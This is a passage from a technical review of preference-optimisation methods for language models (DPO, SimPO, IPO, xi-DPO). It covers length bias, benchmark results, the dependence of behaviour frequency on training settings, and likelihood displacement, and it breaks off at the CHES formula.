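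Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found the same tendency in newer data. They trained models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, in which four human raters judged each comparison, and DPO lengthened answers at both sizes. Their alternative loss includes a separate parameter for the raters' liking for long answers, so training can account for those votes without making the policy as verbose. It removed about half of the lengthening with no loss in judged quality. They also prove that whether all raters share a bias towards long answers or longer answers really are better cannot be determined from the votes alone, so someone has to decide how long the answers should be.

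### What happens without length normalisation

To test SimPO's division by length, Meng and colleagues removed it when training two models. They had fine-tuned Mistral-Base themselves from a pretrained model, while Mistral-Instruct's developer had already tuned it to follow instructions. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers to its own on 805 questions, adjusted for answer length.

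Without length normalisation, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct. The models produced long, repetitive text. In pairs whose chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the chosen response still had the lower reward after training, so training had largely failed on those pairs.

The researchers also measured how strongly a held-out response's average log-probability correlated with its length. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, similar to the SFT model. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference log-probability cancels much of the effect of length, as in the worked pair.

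These correlations are a poor guide to how long the answers are. Removing normalisation lengthened Mistral-Base's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 26%, but shortened Mistral-Instruct's by 6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, answers from both models became more than 20% longer. Full SimPO, despite having the lowest correlation, wrote longer answers than DPO in three of the four main settings:

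| Setting | DPO win rate | SimPO win rate | Length before | Length after DPO | Length after SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 |

The win rates are length-controlled, and the lengths are averages over the AlpacaEval 2 answers. Meng and colleagues claim in their abstract that SimPO improves results "without substantially increasing response length". That fits the Llama-3-Instruct results, but Mistral-Base's answers more than doubled in length. Still, SimPO's length-controlled scores show that its gains over DPO don't come only from longer answers.

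The preference data help explain the difference between settings. The Base models trained on stored UltraFeedback responses, and in the Mistral-Base data the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones. Each Instruct model instead generated five new responses per prompt, from which a reward model selected the best and the worst. In the Mistral-Instruct data, these two were of similar length. Dividing by length stops the number of tokens from directly inflating or deflating the reward, but the model can still learn that preferred answers cover more points, and so write longer answers.

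Adding length normalisation to DPO gave mixed results. On Mistral-Base, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's, so most of SimPO's advantage there comes from dividing by length, and little from removing the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%.

The target margin, γ, had a smaller effect. Setting it to 0 lowered SimPO's score from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct, where γ had been only 0.3. As γ increased, SimPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately throughout the range tested, but its win rate rose and then fell.

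A developer who watches only average length could miss other changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias, such as length, can redirect training pressure towards another bias.

### The 2024 benchmark results

SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points higher than DPO's across all four settings. Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, has a judge compare answers with those of an early GPT-4 model. SimPO's lead over DPO there ranged from 1.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct to 7.5 on Llama-3-Base.

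SimPO's advantage over DPO in raw win rate disappeared when Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst responses. Both methods scored 47.5%. DPO's length-controlled score rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. Since the raw win rates were equal, SimPO's remaining lead came from giving shorter answers. The better labels raised DPO's length-controlled score by more than switching from DPO to SimPO did.

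The best-known SimPO model was Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, built on a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. SimPO raised that model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%, while DPO raised it to 67.8%. The SimPO score was well above the 55.0% of GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model that was also the judge, which suggests that the benchmark rewarded style as well as ability. On Arena-Hard, DPO and SimPO were nearly tied at 58.9% and 59.1%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, SimPO moved the model from 36th place to 25th, making it the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024.

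These scores come from models and judges that newer ones have since replaced. They also depended on the training setup. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that work on LMPO, another preference-training method, reported failing to reproduce SimPO's results.

### Learning rate and forgetting

Meng and colleagues stress that SimPO needs careful tuning, as do the methods they compared it with. They searched four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for each method. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, SimPO can produce incoherent or endlessly repetitive text. The best learning rate varied, as did the best γ and β. Their final settings required the chosen response to lead the rejected one by 0.12 nats per token on Mistral-Instruct and by 0.8 on Mistral-Base.

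After they released their Llama-3 models, users reported that performance had fallen on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again at lower learning rates and compared the results:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
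| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat benchmark score by nine points but lowered the mathematics score by almost twenty. Choosing a model by its chat score would therefore have selected the one whose mathematics score had fallen most. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B's mathematics score stayed between 87.4 and 88.3 across a similar range of learning rates.

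The missing reference model does not seem to explain the forgetting, because DPO, which has one, did no better. In the original Llama-3-Instruct experiment, which used a different version of the mathematics test, the score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and to 50.7 with SimPO. Adding an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses, protected mathematics more effectively than keeping the reference model. In the runs labelled by ArmoRM, it raised SimPO's mathematics score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

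Meng and colleagues also warn that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty, and that their training data mainly concerned helpfulness. None of their main benchmarks measures how often a model refuses or flatters.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

DPO came with a derivation from the RLHF objective, whereas SimPO began as a practical modification. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied a derivation afterwards. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses:

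$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The steps then follow DPO's. The best policy makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)/α). Solving for the reward gives α log π\*(y | x) + α log Z(x), and the term with Z(x) cancels as before:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\alpha \log \pi^*(y_1 \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)\right)$$

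This is SimPO's comparison without its two distinctive features, the division by length and the target margin. The derivation produces neither, and Çağatan and Akgün say that both are empirical additions.

DPO would give the same result with a reference model that assigned every response equal probability, since equal terms cancel. The ideal solution therefore favours fluent English over random tokens only to the extent that the reward does. With α = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, which is negligible against the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. SimPO models write well, probably because training starts from a fluent model and takes small steps, which the ideal solution doesn't take into account.

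Çağatan and Akgün next tested whether the objective works online, with new responses sampled from the policy throughout training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate reward model and an entropy bonus divided by response length. All three models over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, although ordinary KL-penalised training worked well at that rate. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the smallest and largest models. The 2.8B model still over-optimised, even at half that rate, and never beat its SFT starting point.

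The entropy bonus did not explain the stable runs either, since the 1B model did about equally well at the lower learning rate with the bonus set to zero. In runs that went wrong, the bonus tended to rise as quality fell.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term changes as the policy drifts. A KL penalty grows with distance from the reference model and pulls the policy back, but an entropy bonus grows whenever the policy assigns its own responses less probability, so it can reward further drift. To test this explanation, they reversed only the sign of the bonus. The 1B model then stayed stable at 10⁻⁶, but no setting they tried produced stable improvement in the 2.8B model. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

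They suggest that SimPO often works offline because the stored responses limit where training can go, and because the fixed target margin stands in for the margin that DPO's reference model supplies. As evidence, they tracked the difference between the reference log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during a DPO run on the 1B model, which stayed within a narrow range. But they plotted averages over whole batches, which can hide large variation between pairs. In the worked pair, the difference in reference log-probabilities is −59 nats.

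### Choosing the target margin

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, examined why β and γ are hard to tune together. They divided preference data by the gap between the average log-probabilities of the two responses, then trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO at several values of γ. GPT-4 judged the results. The required lead in this table is γ/β:

| Data | β | γ | Required lead (nats per token) | Win rate |
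| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Low gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Low gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that low-gap data is far more sensitive to γ, but they also used a different β for each group. The required lead reached 3 nats per token on the low-gap data, which means a typical chosen token had to be 20 times as probable as a typical rejected one. On the high-gap data, the required lead never exceeded 0.6 nats per token. The near-total failure at γ = 6 may therefore be due more to the extreme target than to the type of data.

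Their analysis of β is more convincing. If we ignore γ, a pair that the policy orders correctly by 0.5 nats per token has a weight of 0.076 at β = 5 but only 0.007 at β = 10, so the larger β effectively removes the pair from training. A pair with the same gap in the wrong direction keeps a weight above 0.9 at both values. Changing β therefore changes which examples the model learns from, as well as how strict a given γ is.

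The proposed replacement, ξ-DPO, divides the gap between the two average log-probabilities by the size of their sum. This ratio lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. In the worked pair it is 0.3/2.7, or 0.11. Training minimises the squared distance between the ratio and a single target, ξ, and gives almost no weight to pairs that have passed the target. The developer computes the ratio for every pair before training, then sets ξ at the 95th percentile of these ratios if a strong reward model labelled the data, or the 99.9th if a weaker one did.

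The target this produces can be very hard to reach. On one Llama-3 dataset, ξ was 0.9. A pair reaches that only when the rejected response's average log-probability is 19 times the chosen one's, for example −1.9 against −0.1. At the start of training, almost every pair falls short.

On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's in all four settings that Fan and colleagues tested. AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO that brings back the reference model to set a different margin for each pair, also beat SimPO in all four settings and scored higher than ξ-DPO in one. Using a single γ for the whole dataset therefore seems to limit SimPO, although these comparisons measured answer quality, not how often a behaviour appeared.

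## Why a pairwise loss leaves behaviour frequency undetermined

The DPO and SimPO losses compare the policy's scores for two stored responses, and neither contains a term for how often the model shows a behaviour. The preference data do not determine this frequency indirectly either, because many policies fit the same pairs equally well, and even DPO's ideal solution does not match the raters' proportions. If every label favours the same kind of response, no finite solution exists. The argument is a derivation, and most of its numbers come from the formulas rather than from measurements on trained models.

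### One equation for two probabilities

Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in the worked DPO pair both fall by 10 nats, from −120 and −60 to −130 and −70. Each response is now 22,000 times less probable, but the margin is the same and the loss is still 0.744. If they fall instead to −125 and −85, the margin rises to 1.9 and the loss drops to 0.139, although both responses have become less probable. The loss keeps approaching zero as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster than the chosen one's.

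Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, work out which policies fit a pair perfectly. They replace the hard label, under which the chosen response should always win, with a soft one, under which it should win with probability 1 − ε. The implicit rewards match this target when

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \eta\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

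This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, ε is 1/11, β is 1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, so η is 10 × 2 = 20. A policy with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 fits perfectly, and both responses have become more probable. A policy with 0.004 and 0.0002 fits just as well, and both have become less probable. (The paper prints 0.001 and 0.0002 as its second solution, but their ratio is 5, which looks like a slip.)

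The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can move along a line without changing the loss. The line starts just above zero and ends at 0.952 for the chosen response and 0.048 for the rejected one, where the two add up to 1. If the chosen response were the only refusal the model could write, the model's refusal rate could be anywhere between almost 0% and 95.2% at the same loss.

The behaviour may also appear in responses that the data never compare. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model, and data that compare only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two minimises the loss, whether the third response has a probability of 1% or 99%. Real datasets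 also leave out nearly everything the model could write.

A low DPO loss guarantees a level of preference accuracy, but not how often the model shows a behaviour. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define "contextual preference accuracy" as how often the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 means a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the probability ratios between the paired responses had moved in the right direction.

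Many policies fit the preference pairs, so the one a model reaches depends on where it started and on how its shared parameters respond to each update. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example, with a restricted set of possible rewards, in which even DPO's exact optimum lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The next section follows the probability that the two responses lose.

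### The ideal solution multiplies the odds

Now suppose that the data compare all responses often enough to reveal every reward difference, and that training reaches the exact optimum. DPO's solution is then unique, and each behaviour has a definite frequency. The calculation is simple if the reward depends only on whether a response shows the behaviour. Call the reward gap Δ, and let p(S) be the total probability of the responses that show it. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities on each side gives

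$$\frac{p^*(S)}{1-p^*(S)} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}$$

If raters prefer the behaviour 75% of the time, Δ is ln 3 and the odds are multiplied by 3^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A behaviour that appears in 1% of the reference model's responses has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 596 to 1, so its frequency rises to 99.8%. With β = 1, the odds only triple, and the frequency rises to 2.9%.

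| Frequency before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 2.4% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 71.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 96.4% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 99.998% |
| 75% | 90% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

All of these figures are for the same 75% preference. The ideal frequency is also 75% in only one cell, where β is 1 and the model started at 50%. A model that already showed the behaviour 75% of the time would not stay there at any of these values of β.

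Small changes in the labels matter too. At β = 0.1 and a starting frequency of 1%, a 55% preference for the behaviour gives an ideal frequency of 7%, a 60% preference gives 37% and a 75% preference gives 99.8%. A labelling error of five percentage points can therefore change the ideal frequency fivefold. RLHF with the same reward and β has the same optimum, so none of this is specific to DPO.

Amplifying a preference can be useful, because developers often want the better response every time. Rafailov and colleagues argue that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should be able to recognise it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Amplification is less useful when people legitimately differ. If 75% of users prefer short answers and 25% prefer long ones, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 almost never gives the minority what they want. In their survey, Liu and colleagues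 likewise criticise DPO for treating annotators as if they all shared one set of preferences, which skews the model towards the majority.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The policy has to be able to represent the optimum, and Gopalan and colleagues showed that real networks may not be able to. The preferences also have to fit the Bradley-Terry model, and Wills and colleagues point out that even a consistent ranking may not fit it. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. If the true figure is 80%, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, however large the network is.

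The assumption that reward depends only on the behaviour is the least realistic, and relaxing it can reverse the result. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses show the behaviour and have a reward of ln 3. Of the rest, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% are excellent for unrelated reasons, with a reward of 2 ln 3. Raters still prefer a response that shows the behaviour to a random one that doesn't 74.5% of the time. But at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the excellent responses by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the weight of those that show the behaviour by only 59,049. The behaviour's frequency falls from 1% to about 0.002%. The share of labels that favour a behaviour therefore doesn't determine whether its ideal frequency rises or falls.

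### One-sided labels and the stopping time

When a response always wins, the ideal margin is infinite instead of ln 3, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress that this holds however strong the KL penalty is, because no finite penalty can balance an infinite reward gap.

Unanimous labels are common in real datasets. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about 51% of the time, and with only one rater the label is always unanimous. This may not cause a problem if the labels on similar pairs disagree and the network cannot distinguish those pairs, because it then has to fit an intermediate preference, much as it would with a soft label. But when every pair favours the same behaviour, as when the chosen response is always a refusal, the data sets no limit on how far training can push the model towards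 that behaviour.

The margin then depends on how long and how fast the model trains. Suppose that each small step raises the margin m in proportion to the pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−m). Starting from zero, the margin after t steps satisfies

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + \kappa t$$

where κ is proportional to the learning rate. For large margins, m is roughly ln(κt), so it grows slowly but never stops. If the odds of the behaviour grow in step with this margin, with β = 1 and a starting frequency of 1%, the outcomes are:

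| Learning rate × steps (κt) | Margin | Behaviour frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 99% |

All four rows use the same preference data. The figures illustrate how the results depend on training time, but they are not predictions for a real network, because a real network updates many pairs at once through shared parameters.

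Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the limiting case in a small simulation. They trained a policy on three possible responses, with one label for each pair, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every strength of KL penalty they tried, and ten repetitions agreed closely. They expect the reverse problem to be more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and few labels, a response may appear in only one comparison and lose it, and DPO then pushes its probability towards zero.

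In theory, RLHF faces the same infinite gap, but they argue that it has some accidental protection. Its separate reward model never fits one-sided labels perfectly, and developers also regularise it, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO loses this protection when it drops the reward model. Early stopping can replace the protection, but it does not supply the missing second equation. Asadi and colleagues note that a pair remains underspecified even when training stops before the model overfits its hard labels.

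### IPO's finite target

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) is Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer to the infinite margin. It gives each pair a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger margins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

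In IPO, τ weights the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the squared loss targets a gain of 5 nats for the chosen response over the rejected one, and pulls the policy back if the gain is larger. If two responses start at 50% each and one always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 100% for any β. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at τ = 0.1 and 62% at τ = 1, so the developer's choice of penalty weight affects the result again.

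The ideal policy behind this loss, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)$$

where p(y ≻ μ) is the response's average win rate against the responses in the data. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). Under the simplified assumptions of the table above, a 75% preference at τ = 0.1 raises a behaviour from 1% to 11%, compared with 99.8% for DPO at β = 0.1. If the behaviour always wins, IPO raises it to 60%.

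These frequencies still depend on the developer's choice of τ rather than on a target frequency in the data. They can also depend on which responses the data contain, because each response's score is an average over the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimum in terms of the preferences, the way pairs are sampled and the reference model. The formula holds only if every response has some chance of appearing in the data. Otherwise, the three-response example applies to IPO as much as to DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* objects that IPO, like DPO, lets each response's own probability drift.

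IPO's target is also relative to the starting model. Chen and colleagues observe that the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one only if the constant is larger than the reference model's bias against it. In the worked pair, τ = 0.1 would move the gap from −59 nats to −54.

Asadi and colleagues attribute IPO's protection to its soft labels rather than its squared loss, because DPO's loss also has a finite target when the labels are soft. That target can still be very large. If the chosen response should win with probability 0.9, the target margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, reaching it means raising the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 22 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion.

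Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to later work. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was below DPO's in all four settings, by 3.3 to 6.5 points. Win rates measure answer quality, so we can't tell from them whether IPO keeps a behaviour's frequency steadier than DPO does.

### The same preference under SimPO

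SimPO's loss also stays the same when the average log-probability per token rises or falls by the same amount for both responses. Meng and colleagues saw a change of this kind when they increased γ. The gap between the two responses widened, while the average log-probability of the chosen responses tended to fall.

The two methods differ in what they aim for. Take γ = 0, β = 2 and a 75% preference. SimPO's loss is lowest when β times the gap in average log-probability equals ln 3, which means a gap of 0.55 nats per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that comes to 110 nats in total. DPO at β = 0.1 aims for 11 nats on top of whatever gap the reference model already has:

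| Gap before training (nats) | DPO's target gap | SimPO's target gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −40 | −29 | 110 |
| 0 | 11 | 110 |
| 150 | 161 | 110 |

In the last row, SimPO's optimum requires the gap to shrink, even though raters prefer the chosen response. Setting γ to 1 raises SimPO's target to about 210 nats.

SimPO's target doesn't include the behaviour's starting frequency. In DPO's ideal solution, the preference multiplies the reference model's odds of showing the behaviour by 3¹⁰. If every response had 200 tokens, SimPO's ideal solution would instead divide the number of possible responses with the behaviour by the number without it, and multiply the result by 3¹⁰⁰. Most of the token strings counted would be gibberish.

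When the two responses differ in length, meeting SimPO's target does not guarantee that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. In the worked pair, the chosen response averages −1.2 nats per token over 100 tokens. SimPO's target for a 75% preference is met if the 40-token rejected response averages −1.75. The total log-probabilities are then −120 and −70 nats, so the rejected response is e⁵⁰ times as probable as the chosen one.

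With one-sided labels, SimPO's target margin also sets no upper limit on the chosen response's lead, unlike IPO's target. The loss keeps falling after the lead passes γ/β, and a larger γ only means that the gradient weakens later. A later section covers how this threshold relates to collapsed output.

### Why real runs stop far short

When 75% of raters prefer a behaviour, the trained model does not usually show it in 99.8% of responses, and no finite run reaches an infinite margin. The gradient from each pair shrinks as its margin grows, and developers use small learning rates and stop after a limited number of steps. In varied data, pairs that favour the behaviour also compete with pairs about other things, and all of them update the same parameters.

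A model can also satisfy the loss on stored text without changing its general behaviour much. An 11-nat gain can come from just three tokens in the chosen response rising from a probability of 0.025 to nearly 1, at 3.7 nats each, rather than from small changes at every token. If those tokens are specific to that response, the model's answers to other prompts may hardly change, but if they open a refusal, such as "I can't", the same gain could affect thousands of prompts.

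Raising β limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but does not set how often it shows a behaviour. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced an overshoot in the disagreement rate of DPO-trained agents only from 93.9% to 72.5%.

A moderate frequency after training can therefore result from the training schedule. If a model shows a behaviour in 20% of its responses when a run ends, another pass through the same pairs could move that rate further, even though the raters have given no new preferences.

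## Likelihood displacement and the fall in refusal rates

The probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses are lower than at the start of training. The loss can fall even when both responses in a pair become less probable, and other responses then gain the probability that the pair loses. They call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for example when they have the opposite meaning.

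### A three-token example

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with output vectors (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), and a hidden state of (2, 0). The scores are 2, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%. Now suppose that A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. The gap between their log-probabilities equals the gap between their scores, which is 0.2 times the second coordinate of the hidden state. The first coordinate has no effect on the gap, so the gradient points entirely along the second:

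| Hidden state | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C | Gap between A and B (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 46.5% | 38.1% | 15.5% | 0.2 |
| (2, 2) | 40.2% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 0.4 |
| (2, 3) | 28.1% | 15.4% | 56.5% | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 15.6% | 7.0% | 77.4% | 0.8 |

With β = 1 and the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371 even though A has lost two thirds of its probability. The model now mostly produces C, which was not in the pair.

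A and B have nearly the same output vector, and the small difference between them points in C's direction. Each unit of movement raises A's score by 0.1 and C's by 1. A's probability rises at first, reaching 47.2% within the first half unit, then falls once C is common enough to outweigh that gain.

Suppose A, B and C stand for "No", "Never" and "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" has then made it say "Yes". Training it to prefer "No" to "Yes" instead works much better. The gradient then points along (1, −0.9), and one step in that direction moves the hidden state to (3, −0.9), where the probabilities are 45% for "No", 54% for "Never" and 1% for "Yes". "No" has again lost probability, but only to "Never", which means much the same, and the share of negative answers has risen from 94% to 99%.

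The example moves only the hidden state and keeps the output vectors fixed, whereas real training changes both. For a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that updating the output vectors always raises the chosen token's probability. Displacement therefore occurs only if the effect of moving the hidden state outweighs this increase.

### Experiments with one prompt and one token

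Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. Each of their prompts gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked the model if it would say it. After one pass of SFT on single-word answers, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, to rule out unstable optimisation as an explanation.

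| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Opposite or different answers that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

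Displacement therefore does not require a small model or a large dataset. It also occurred in models trained without SFT, and with IPO, despite its finite target margin. Opposite answers gained probability only when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, as in the three-token example.

The table makes the damage look more lasting than it was. Each fall is the largest between any two steps, so it may start from a peak that training produced. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points by step 5. But by step 25, nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a leading space, which are separate tokens from "No" in the model's vocabulary. The chosen token had almost no probability left, but a detector that ignores capitals and spaces would have counted nearly every answer as a no. On Llama-3-8B, "Sure" gained 79 points by step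 5 in four of the five stable runs, while "No" and "Never" each gained noticeably in only one run. By step 100, "Sure" was far more probable than before training in all five.

The meaning of the model's answer thus depended on when training stopped. After five steps, the OLMo model often gave the opposite of the preferred answer. Twenty steps later, it gave the preferred answer with a different spelling.

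### When an update lowers the chosen response

With longer responses, there is a simple test for which pairs will cause trouble. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For one pair and one small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

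$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The chosen response loses probability when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is larger than ‖g_w‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this coupling of the two responses gradient entanglement.

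Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is then 1.2. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the rejected response by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the gap between them grows by 2.6 even though both fall. To first order, the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, however similar the directions of the two gradients are. A larger gradient is more likely when the rejected response is long, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens.

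Under SimPO, the same condition applies to gradients divided by the number of tokens in each response. Length alone no longer makes the rejected response's gradient larger, but displacement can still occur whenever the averaged gradients satisfy the condition.

Computing two full gradients for every pair in a dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure from the hidden states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

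$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \left\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\ \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \right\|^2$$

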